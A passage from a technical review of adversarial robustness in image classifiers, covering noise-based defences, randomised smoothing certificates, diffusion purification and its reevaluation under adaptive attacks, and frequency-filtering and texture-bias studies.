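| 0.25 | 13.9 | – | 62.2% |

The standard network loses 23 points of accuracy at a noise level of 0.058, while a noise-trained network still scores 90.4% at 0.075. The two results come from different network designs and different kinds of noise, but most of the gap must come from training. So at moderate noise levels, the image still contains much of the class information that a standard network misses, and another network can use it.

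Even 62.2% is a lower bound on the accuracy possible at a sigma of 0.25. The same network classified 99.4% of its training images correctly at that noise level, although Ford and colleagues drew new noise each time they used an image. The noisy images therefore still contained enough information for the network to recognise familiar photographs. It often failed on new ones, but more training data or a better method might narrow that gap.

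Larger images can take more noise per value. Doubling an image's resolution gives it four times as many values, which doubles the distance between two images but leaves the noise along any one direction unchanged. Ford and colleagues trained ImageNet networks to choose among 1,000 classes. The one trained and tested without noise scored 75.9%, while the noise-trained networks scored 73.9% at a sigma of 0.1, 65.2% at 0.4 and 54.0% at 0.8.

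Accuracy on noisy images can also depend on changes that people can hardly see. A noise-trained ImageNet network scored 57% on images with severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% on similar noisy images that had gone through JPEG compression. The class information probably survived the compression, even though the network could no longer decode it reliably.

### Adding noise to undo an attack

A defender can also add random noise to a perturbed image before classifying it, to try to disrupt delta. Too little noise leaves the attack working and too much hides the object, so the defense depends on a level in between that does neither.

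Dziedzic and Krishnan measured both sides of this trade-off. They attacked standard networks with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. These attacks reduced accuracy to zero. Adding a suitable amount of noise, a defence the attacker did not know about, brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The same networks scored 93.56% and 76.13% on clean images without noise.

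Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise all gave similar results to lossy compression when they changed the image by the same Euclidean distance. On clean CIFAR-10 images, uniform noise of up to ±0.03 per value lowered accuracy by about one point, and noise of up to ±0.1 lowered it by 23 points.

The noise that restored the correct labels did not erase the perturbations. Ford and colleagues found one CIFAR-10 error at a distance of 0.159 from the original image. In one of their experiments, Dziedzic and Krishnan used Gaussian noise of about 0.03. A perturbation of length 0.159 is about 5.3 times that noise level, so an ideal observer would detect it 99.6% of the time.

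The attack fails because it minimises distance and so stops just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class scores barely higher than the true one. If the boundary were flat, random noise would move such an image back across it at most half the time. Recovery rates of 85% mean the boundary must curve around many of these images, so that most of their surroundings belong to the true class. Ford and colleagues' flat boundary is therefore a fair approximation when seen from the original image, but a poor one close to the misclassified image.

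Dziedzic and Krishnan's measurements support this explanation. A network's output curved about ten times more sharply around perturbed images than around the originals, so its predictions for the perturbed images were much less stable.

An attacker can prevent noise from restoring the true class by pushing the image further past the decision boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan classified 100 noisy copies of an attacked ImageNet photograph at each of many noise levels. With a very small perturbation, the most common answer changed from the wrong class to the true class as the noise increased, and then to unrelated classes. As they enlarged the perturbation, the range of noise that gave the true class shrank and eventually disappeared, although people still could not see the perturbation. This fits Crawford and colleagues' result that random flips, crops and colour changes rarely undid PGD perturbations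 of the maximum allowed size.

Knowing roughly what the defender will do helps the attacker even more. On a sample of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a network with Gaussian noise added to its input scored 92.5% without an attack. Its score fell to 23.8% when an attacker used a single adaptive step designed for Laplace noise.

Classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common answer makes the defence more accurate. With 128 copies, the network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images came within three points of its accuracy on unattacked images. But an attacker who optimised against the same kind of vote could reduce accuracy to zero.

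### Where the class changes in a diffusion model

A diffusion model gives a better idea of when an image's class is lost than a network that classifies the noisy image directly, because the diffusion model is trained to remove noise, while the classifier may fail because it has never learned to deal with it. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) ran "forward-backward experiments" on 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet photographs. They added noise to a photograph up to some time t, used the model to remove it, and compared the result with the original.

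The noisy image at time t is

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · noise

where a_t falls from about 1 at the start to about 0 at the final time T, when only noise remains. The model was never told the class of the photograph. If its output still shows the original class, that information must have come from the noisy image.

At small t, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. Around T/2, the class changed abruptly, and the chance of getting the original class back fell to nearly that of a random guess. Some details of the original image remained even after the class changed. In one series, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and later a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another, the armrests of a sofa were shaped like the headlights of the earlier car.

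Sclocchi and colleagues passed 10,000 original photographs and their regenerated versions through an image classifier and compared its responses layer by layer. The early layers, which respond to edges and textures, changed first, but gradually. The final layer, which determines the class, stayed similar for longer and then changed sharply around T/2. After that point, the early layers were the most similar.

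The experiment somewhat understates how much class information the noisy image contains, because the model draws one plausible photograph at random. Suppose that, given a noisy image, one class has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each. Choosing the most likely class is right 40% of the time, but a random draw matches the true class only 22% of the time (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²).

Many diffusion models increase the noise variance added at each step linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. On that schedule, the time T/2 corresponds roughly to a sigma of 1.7 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Averaging each 8-by-8 block of pixels would shrink the photograph to the size of a CIFAR image and reduce sigma to about 0.21. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still scored 62.2% at a similar sigma of 0.25, although averaging discards detail and ImageNet has many more classes.

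A perturbation of 8/255 at every value of a 256-by-256 photograph has a length of 13.9. At a sigma of 1.7 its strength is about 8, so an ideal observer could still detect it when the diffusion model has already lost the class. Noise strong enough to hide this perturbation from such an observer would therefore destroy the class first. Purification adds less noise and then uses a diffusion model to replace fine detail, so it has to work by some means other than hiding the perturbation in noise.

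### Why the change is abrupt

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the sudden change using artificial data with a tree structure. A class produces two symbols, each symbol produces two more, and so on down to the visible symbols at the bottom. In one version, there are 32 symbols and each can produce eight pairs. No two symbols share a pair, so only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs occur.

A decoder that knows these rules can correct errors, because a wrong symbol usually creates an impossible pair. Let p be the average probability that the decoder gives to the correct symbol at one level. At the next level up, this becomes approximately

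p′ = [p² + 0.007(1 − p²)] / [p² + 0.25(1 − p²)]

If p starts at 0.35 at the bottom, repeating the formula over ten levels raises it to about 0.97, so the decoder almost certainly finds the class. If p starts at 0.25, it falls to about 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. The threshold is about 0.29. A small difference in the certainty of the visible symbols grows through the levels of the tree and can determine whether the decoder finds the class.

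The class can be recovered from a noisy image only if the rules exclude enough combinations. If each symbol had more than 16 possible pairs, even a little noise would spread up a very deep tree and make the class unrecoverable. Sclocchi and colleagues assume a perfect decoder with access to all the rules, which no trained network has, and real photographs are not strict trees. The calculation still reproduces the pattern in ImageNet, where the class changes suddenly and the details change gradually.

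The theory also predicts that if the class sits at the top of a tree, large parts of an image should change together near the transition. A follow-up paper, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), tested this by dividing ImageNet photographs into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and measuring how strongly the changes in different patches were correlated. The correlation peaked at about 0.6 to 0.7 of T, where the class changed. This fraction is not directly comparable with the earlier T/2 because the two experiments used different diffusion models.

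They found a similar peak in text. When a language model restored paragraphs in which about 60% of the words or word fragments were hidden, changes were correlated over seven or eight positions, a longer range than when more or fewer were hidden. Data with ordinary spatial correlations but no tree structure did not produce this peak. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) presents these results together as evidence that images and text are both built from parts that contain smaller parts.

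These experiments show how much random noise an ordinary photograph can take before its class is lost. None of them used adversarial perturbations, and an attacker who targets the diffusion model itself might change the class with a much smaller perturbation.

### A vote with a guarantee

An attacker who knows about a vote over noisy copies can still defeat it with a long enough perturbation. Randomised smoothing turns the vote into a guarantee against every shorter one. The method classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the most common class. If p is the probability that the network gives this class to a noisy copy, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

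R = sigma · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster way to estimate this radius, credits the proof to Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

The guarantee follows from the ideal-observer calculation. Noisy copies of x and of x + delta are hard to tell apart when |delta|/sigma is small, so no classifier can treat them very differently. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to delta. For that classifier, the perturbation lowers the probability of the top class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |delta|/sigma), which stays above one half as long as |delta| is less than R. Three cases show how the noise level and the probability combine:

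| Sigma | Probability of the top class | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

More noise enlarges the radius only if the network's confidence stays high. The noise in the last row is four times as strong as in the first, but the radius is less than half as large.

The true value of p is unknown, so the defender estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. This limits the radius even when every vote agrees. With 10,000 copies and a 0.1% risk of error, a unanimous vote establishes only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2 times sigma. At a sigma of 0.25, the radius is therefore at most 0.80. A guarantee against every perturbation of up to 8/255 per value requires a radius of 1.74, so sigma must be at least 0.54.

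Weak noise cannot certify large radii, and strong noise lowers accuracy at small radii, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between images, using levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE*, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time.

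### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least that radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10 using L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. An L1 radius of 3 allows, for example, three values to change from black to white. A change of 8/255 at every value has an L1 size of 96, far outside the radii in the paper.

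| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, standard network | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Uniform noise, noise-trained network | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Laplace noise, the paper's own method | 84.3% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 76.1% |

With a standard network, the vote is no better than guessing among ten classes. Training the network on noisy images raises certified accuracy to 69.8% at the smallest radius. The new method in the last row appears to do much better, but it replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image. Its figures come from the paper that introduced it and need independent confirmation.

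A defender can put a denoiser in front of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs instead of training one on noisy images, which lets researchers use large existing models. The smoothing guarantee still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as a single network. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a classifier that scores 88.6% on clean ImageNet images, and tests them at noise levels of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. This range includes the level of roughly 1.7 at which the class changed in the forward-backward experiments.

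Denoised images differ from the photographs the classifier learned from, which lowers its accuracy somewhat. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle this difference. On CIFAR-10, this training raised certified accuracy by 2.7 points at an L2 radius of 0.75 and by 3.8 points at a radius of 1.00, the best results in the paper's comparison at those radii. At radii below 0.50, a 2019 method that trains the classifier on attacks against its own smoothed version had higher certified accuracy.

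A certificate is stronger evidence that x + delta still determines the true class than robust accuracy under an attack is. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case perturbation, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound, apart from a small risk of sampling error. A certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including those from an attacker who knows the whole system. It also rules out label leaking as an explanation, because the prediction is the same whether the perturbation encodes the true class, encodes a wrong one, or is absent.

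A low certified accuracy is much weaker evidence than a high one. The guarantee uses only the probability of the top class and assumes the worst classifier consistent with that probability, so an image without a certificate may still be easy to classify after an attack.

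## Recovering the true class by denoising

Researchers can also test denoisers on perturbations too large for a certified guarantee. A successful recovery shows that the image still contained information about the true class, but it is weaker evidence that the denoiser is robust if the attacker didn't know about the denoiser.

### Denoisers that the attacker ignored

In *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, to turn attacked photographs back into clean ones. They used four attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and kept only the perturbed images that fooled the Inception v3 network. The autoencoder received each image with maps of its spatial frequencies and local irregularity.

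After denoising, Inception v3 again gave the original class for 80.3% of the images attacked with FGSM and 79.5% of those attacked with PGD. The figures were 72.1% for DeepFool and 69.2% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Shah and colleagues also trained a detector to tell attacked photographs from clean ones. It was right at least about 97% of the time for FGSM and PGD, but only about half the time for the other two attacks, no better than chance. The autoencoder therefore restored the class of many attacked images that the detector could not reliably tell from clean ones.

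Minimal perturbations are easy to undo, which makes this result less surprising. Dziedzic and Krishnan had already restored about 70% accuracy on ImageNet with random noise and no trained denoiser. The autoencoder may have learned little that is specific to perturbations.

Label leaking is another possible explanation, at least for FGSM, because the autoencoder trained on attacked images paired with clean ones. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their defence still needs testing against adaptive attacks.

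### Why a small pixel error is not enough

In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) tried to recover both the clean image x and the perturbation delta from the perturbed image x + delta. Their denoiser estimates x, and subtracting that estimate from the perturbed image gives an estimate of delta. They tested whether the attacked network classified the estimate of x as it had classified the clean image. They also added the estimated delta to the clean image and tested whether the network made the same mistake as it had on the perturbed image.

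They compared three denoisers on ImageNet photographs attacked with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The first trained only to minimise pixel error. The second, from earlier work on denoised smoothing, also trained to restore the clean prediction. Their own denoiser trained to minimise

pixel error + 0.025 · (mismatch on the estimate of x + mismatch on the estimate of x + delta)

where each mismatch compares a classifier's prediction for the estimate with its prediction for the real image.

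| Training objective | Pixel error | Clean prediction restored | Mistake reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error only | 9.32 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Pixel error and clean prediction | 19.19 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| Pixel error and both predictions | 13.04 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The denoiser with the smallest pixel error was by far the worst at restoring the prediction. The earlier worked example, in which an attack of 8/255 per value lowers a linear score by 0.96, shows how this can happen. If an image starts with a score of 0.40, the attack takes it to −0.56. Suppose one denoiser removes half of the perturbation. The remaining error is half as long as the original but still points in the attacker's direction, so the score is −0.08 and the prediction is still wrong. Another denoiser removes the whole perturbation but blurs the image. Its pixel error is twice the first denoiser's, but it points in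 an unrelated direction and typically moves the score by only about 0.017, so the score returns to roughly 0.40 and the class is restored.

A denoiser trained on predictions could also succeed without recovering x. It might identify the true class and add a faint pattern that pushes the classifier towards it, in effect a helpful adversarial perturbation. Success would still show that the perturbed image contained information about the true class. The estimate of delta is some evidence against this explanation, because it reproduced the network's mistake on 80.4% of images.

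Gong and colleagues then tested attacks that the denoisers had not been trained on. Their denoiser restored 94.6% of predictions after AutoAttack, and even the one trained only on pixel error restored 84.7%. But when the attacker computed perturbations through both the denoiser and the classifier, their denoiser restored only 36.3%. This adaptive attack had a budget of 20/255, five times the 4/255 common in tests on ImageNet, so the larger budget may explain part of the drop.

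### Who moves last

The order of moves matters in practice too. Some artists and photographers add adversarial perturbations to their pictures before publishing them, to stop others from altering the pictures with image-editing models. They have to choose the perturbation first, and anyone who downloads the picture can then choose a purifier.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such protection methods on 2,100 editing tasks. Its better purifier reconstructs the picture with a diffusion model whose architecture differs from that of the model the protection was designed to disrupt. This purifier was never trained on protected pictures. Purification brought the edited results closer to edits of the unprotected originals by about 3 to 6 decibels of PSNR, a measure of pixel similarity, which means it cut the mean squared difference by about half to three quarters.

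These perturbations target image editors instead of classifiers, so the result concerns an image's content in general and not its class. Zhao and colleagues also report that purification restored the usefulness of "unlearnable" images as training data. Like the poisoned images of Fowl and colleagues, these carry perturbations meant to prevent training. If so, the perturbations had hidden the useful content from the learner without destroying it.

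### Filtering the features inside a network

A perturbation that is faint in the pixels can become strong as it passes through a network's layers. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) examines this in feature maps, which record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position in an image. For a photograph of a digital clock, one map was active mainly around the clock. After an attack that changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 256, the same map was active across much of the picture, and the network classified the image as a space heater.

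In a linear score, such growth can happen in a single step because thousands of tiny changes add up. The next layer adds up many such scores, and an attacker can align the changes in those scores as well. Xie and colleagues found the growth hard to measure, so their evidence for it is mainly pictures of feature maps.

They added filters between the layers to suppress these false responses. The best one, non-local means, replaces the features x_i at each position with

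y_i = (1/C) · Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

where the sum covers every position j, f is a weight that depends on the features at the two positions, and C scales the result. In the best version, positions with similar features count for more. If sixteen similar positions each have an error of 0.8 with a random sign, for example, averaging them reduces the typical error to 0.2. But if an attacker can give all sixteen errors the same sign, averaging doesn't help. The network therefore needs to train against attacks that take the filter into account.

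Xie and colleagues did this with adversarial training, and their test attacks also went through the filters. The filters raised a ResNet-152's accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under a 10-step PGD attack and from 39.2% to 42.6% under a 2,000-step one. Both attacks aimed at a randomly chosen target class, which made them easier to resist than untargeted attacks. Adding layers of the same size without a filter helped less, so the gain did not come only from the network's added size.

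Filtering can also remove useful signal, so each block adds the filtered features to the unfiltered ones through a small learned layer. Without that layer, accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%.

The filters also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images, from 62.3% to 65.3%. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under the 10-step attack rose only from 84% to 85%, and under the 2,000-step attack from 63% to 65%. Much of the gain under attack may therefore come from better classification in general. In networks trained only on clean images, the same filters did not significantly change clean accuracy.

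### Purification with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification, unlike these filters, needs no examples of attacks. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Choose a noise time t\*. For a model with 1,000 steps, the usual choice is 100 steps for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet.
2. Add the corresponding amount of noise to the image, as in the forward-backward experiments.
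3. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from t\* back to zero, which removes the noise a little at a time and adds some fresh noise along the way.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On the common noise schedule, 100 steps correspond to a sigma of about 0.17 and 150 steps to about 0.26. Both are far below the sigma of roughly 1.7 at which ImageNet photographs lost their class, so the class should usually survive.

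Such noise changes which features are worth using, although it does not hide the perturbation. In the earlier example with two Gaussian features, an attack of length 0.25 moved a point from its class mean to the best classifier's decision boundary, almost entirely by changing the second feature, which varies little. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both features raises their variances to 1.09 and 0.10, and the second feature's weight falls from 20 times the first feature's to about 2.2 times. The true class then has a probability of about 83% at the average position of the noisy copies.

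Noise also makes errors more likely on unattacked points. For a point at the class mean, the same calculation gives a probability of correct classification of about 93%, compared with practically 100% without noise. An attacker who expects the noise can still succeed by moving the point 0.60 instead of 0.25. Even a perfect denoiser, based on the exact distribution of the data, would therefore offer only limited protection.

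In the original theory behind DiffPure, adding noise makes the distribution of perturbed images more like that of clean ones, and the reverse process then returns natural-looking images. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025), Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. This was comparable to adversarial training at the time.

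### Why the first evaluations were too favourable

An adaptive attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the whole procedure, including every denoising step. Storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory, so the first evaluations used approximations. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, noted that most researchers relied on an attack that treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. This approximation is reasonable for a slight blur, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so it gives poor directions for the attack.

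Lee and Kim recommended using the full gradient and averaging it over many random draws of noise. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier tests insufficient and used a similar attack with more steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.84% in the first study and 45.83% in the second.

The amount of noise also affects how easy a purifier is to attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that accuracy under attack was highest at a moderate purification length. Shorter purification left gradients easy to compute, and longer purification damaged too many clean images.

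A second problem was how evaluators counted successes. Purification is random, so the same perturbed image may get the right label on one run and a wrong label on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing a single run underestimates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) addressed both problems. It found errors in how earlier software computed the full gradient, including rounding differences in the time steps and missing terms for some purifiers. It also compared different ways of counting. The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers and test samples vary between studies, so small differences mean little.

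| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original claim | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, full gradient | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, full gradient with more steps | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten purifications correct | 17.19% |

The last figure is disastrous for a system that lets an attacker try ten times, but it is a poor measure of whether the class is recoverable. If each purification were right 84% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only about 17% of the time. The majority vote is more informative because it combines what the ten runs recover. Its accuracy was 39.45%, still far below the 91.02% it achieved on clean images.

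On ImageNet at 4/255, the vote kept 29.69% accuracy with one classifier and 32.81% with another, compared with about 77% on clean images.

The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its inventors had reported robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues argue that the original test left out the gradient through the guidance. With that gradient included, a majority vote was right on 25.78% of images.

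Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why purification fails. They argue that an attack with accurate gradients targets the denoiser and makes it generate images that the classifier gets wrong. They describe the denoiser's weights as changing with the input, which is misleading because the weights stay fixed during an attack. The attacker searches for images on which the denoiser makes errors that help the attack. Their practical point still holds. The claim that purification returns natural images assumes an accurate denoiser, but a denoiser that is accurate on typical images can fail on images chosen to exploit its mistakes.

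### What purification does to an image

Liu and Wei found that purified images were farther from the clean originals than the perturbed images were. On CIFAR-10, PGD moved images an average Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the originals, and purification increased the distance to 3.64. The largest change to any one value rose from 0.031 to 0.316. Structural similarity, a measure meant to reflect how alike two images look, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Distance also increased on ImageNet, with other attacks and with random noise in place of an attack.

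Most of this distance has nothing to do with the perturbation. The diffusion model redraws fine detail at random, and this randomness accounted for about 170 times as much of the variation in its output as small changes to the input did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly reports that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths or redirects it. Pixel error is a poor guide to whether the class has been preserved, as in Gong and colleagues' experiment. In Liu and Wei's test, purified clean images had similar pixel error to purified attacked ones, yet a classifier still labelled 86.0% of the purified clean images correctly.

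Liu and Wei then separated two reasons why purification resists attacks. The first is that an attacker does not know which random numbers the purifier will use. To remove this obstacle, they fixed the random numbers and gave them to the attacker. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, under an attack that used approximate gradients, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. If an undefended classifier scores close to zero, randomness accounts for about two thirds of the apparent gain on CIFAR-10 and slightly more than half on ImageNet.

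Averaging the gradient over random draws is supposed to deal with this, but with 15 draws per step it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 59.3% in their test. The resulting perturbations had an average correlation of 0.17 with those computed for the actual random numbers. A stronger attack of the same kind might do better.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had also fixed the random numbers, and Liu and Wei quote its result as 16.8%. That study concluded that these purifiers evade attacks through randomness and cannot purify perturbations. Liu and Wei consider the remaining accuracy genuine protection, though much smaller than first claimed. The fixed-noise figure describes the purifier as a mathematical function, not what a real attacker would achieve, because a defender can keep the random numbers secret.

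The second reason is compression. With the random numbers fixed, purification maps slightly different inputs to nearly the same output. Liu and Wei measured what share of a small random change remained afterwards:

| Purification steps | Share of a small change remaining | Accuracy under attack, random numbers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
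| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

If the 100-step purifier shrank an adversarial perturbation as much as it shrinks a random change, a perturbation of 8/255 would reach the classifier at roughly 1.8/255. Liu and Wei used the fraction of the perturbation that remains and the classifier's sensitivity to predict how well purification would work. They predicted 26.0% accuracy for the 100-step purifier, close to the measured 23.7%. For a version without random noise in its reverse process, they predicted 10.6%, and the measured accuracy was 10.9%.

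Purification compresses some changes much more than others. For Gaussian data, one small step of size h towards more probable images multiplies a change by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the data's variance in the direction of the change. With h = 0.001, a hundred steps preserve about 90% of a change in a direction with variance 1, but only about 0.003% in a direction with variance 0.01. Purification therefore preserves common differences between photographs and removes very rare ones. In the two-Gaussian model, attacks mostly use directions with little variation, which purification compresses most.

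### Perturbations that look more like natural variation

An attacker can exploit this uneven compression by spreading a perturbation smoothly over neighbouring pixels. Kassis and colleagues built such low-frequency perturbations. Their attack does not limit the change to each pixel, but it must keep LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, below 0.05, a threshold taken from earlier research.

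This attack almost completely defeated the majority vote. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with 128 purifications per image, and to zero on ImageNet with all three classifiers. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier did not help, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.78%.

These results concern a different threat from small per-pixel perturbations, because a smooth change can be much larger than 8/255 at some pixels and still satisfy the LPIPS limit. They therefore do not lower the 39.45% that DiffPure kept under the usual budget. The claim that the images still look the same also depends on LPIPS. Kassis and colleagues support it with sample pictures and earlier calibration of the threshold, but did not run a new study with human viewers.

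*TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier that uses a diffusion model in an optimisation procedure. In the paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% under the low-frequency attack, while TARO was substantially more accurate. No independent test has confirmed this yet, and the history of DiffPure and MimicDiffusion is a good reason to wait for one.

### Lost information or a misled decoder

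When an adaptive attack defeats a purifier, the drop in accuracy does not show whether the attack removed the class information or only misled this decoder. Researchers can find out by giving the same perturbed images to a decoder that the attacker did not target.

Liu and Wei computed perturbations for one fixed set of random numbers and then purified the images with another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 23.7% when the random numbers matched. So changing the random numbers recovered the true class for at least 70% of the images that had been misclassified. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.3%, close to the 68.5% for purified clean images.

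Label leaking probably doesn't explain this recovery. The diffusion model and the classifier were both trained on ordinary images, so they could not have learned any pattern by which attacks encode the label in delta. The result is therefore better evidence about what information about x survives the attack than the success of a denoiser trained on attacked images.

Attacks that defeat a majority vote are harder to interpret because they work across many sets of random numbers at once, so switching to another set doesn't change the decoder much. *TARO* includes a more suitable test, which runs its new purifier on images with low-frequency perturbations computed against a standard diffusion purifier. The paper reports that the new purifier remained accurate, which would mean that many of these images also kept their class. Like the paper's other results, this one needs independent confirmation.

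Showing that a perturbation destroyed the class requires showing that the perturbed image could equally well have come from another class. Within a budget of 8/255, that would require two clean images of different classes no more than 16/255 apart. The closest such images that Yang and colleagues found in the CIFAR-10 training set are much farther apart. A purifier's failure at 8/255 is not evidence that a pair within 16/255 exists.

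## Filtered and altered images: what standard networks rely on

One possible reason a small perturbation misleads a network is that the network relies on parts of the image that people hardly use. Researchers can look for this reliance without an attack by altering ordinary photographs in ways that leave the object recognisable and measuring how much accuracy the network loses.

### Fourier filtering

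Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, spacing and strength. Widely spaced stripes, the low frequencies, produce the gradual changes of light and colour across a picture. Closely spaced stripes, the high frequencies, produce fine texture and grain and make edges sharp. The Fourier transform computes how much of each pattern an image contains. A Fourier filter removes some of the patterns and adds the rest back together. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which blurs the image.

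In natural photographs, the power of a pattern falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so a filter can delete many high frequencies and leave the object easy to recognise. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used this to make two altered versions of CIFAR-10. Their low-pass filter kept about 37% of the frequencies. Their random filter deleted about one frequency in ten, the same ones in every image. They trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and another on all the versions together, then tested every network on all three kinds of image:

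| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | On low-pass images | On randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Low-pass | 93.7% | 92.9% | 82.9% |
| Randomly filtered | 93.5% | 65.8% | 94.1% |
| All three | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.7% |

The network trained on randomly filtered images had the largest gap, 28 points, between randomly filtered and low-pass test images. The network trained on ordinary images lost 18 points on low-pass images. A 92-layer network had similar gaps, so extra depth made little difference. On SVHN the largest gap was only 7.9 points, although the low-pass filter there kept 6% of the frequencies.

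These results show that high accuracy on a test set does not prove that a network uses the same evidence as people. Training and test images from one source share their frequency statistics, so a network can rely on these without losing test accuracy. Jo and Bengio conclude that deep networks tend to learn such surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. The data do not fully support the claim about abstract concepts, because the ordinary network still classified 76.6% of low-pass images correctly, far above chance.

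The cause of the loss is also uncertain. Filtering removes fine detail and adds visible artefacts that were absent from the training images, and either change could cause errors. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, so a network can classify images without high frequencies once it has trained on such images. Jo and Bengio suspect that the network became robust only to their particular filters, but they did not test it on a new one. They also judged by eye that people could still recognise the objects, and did not measure how well people did so.

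The network trained on low-pass images provides the best evidence on the second question, whether an altered image still determines its true class. It classified 92.9% of low-pass images correctly, so most of the class information survives the filter, even though the ordinary network fails to use it.

Whether a cue counts as superficial also depends on the test images. In *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) treated texture as superficial and summarised it by counting how often pairs of grey levels occur side by side. They trained classifiers of office objects to ignore this information. Accuracy rose from 11.2% to 14.7% on test photographs with unfamiliar kinds of background, but fell from 40.5% to 34.3% when the backgrounds resembled those in training.

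### Shape against texture

The best-known claim in this area is that standard networks rely heavily on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes ResNets. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture came from different classes. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

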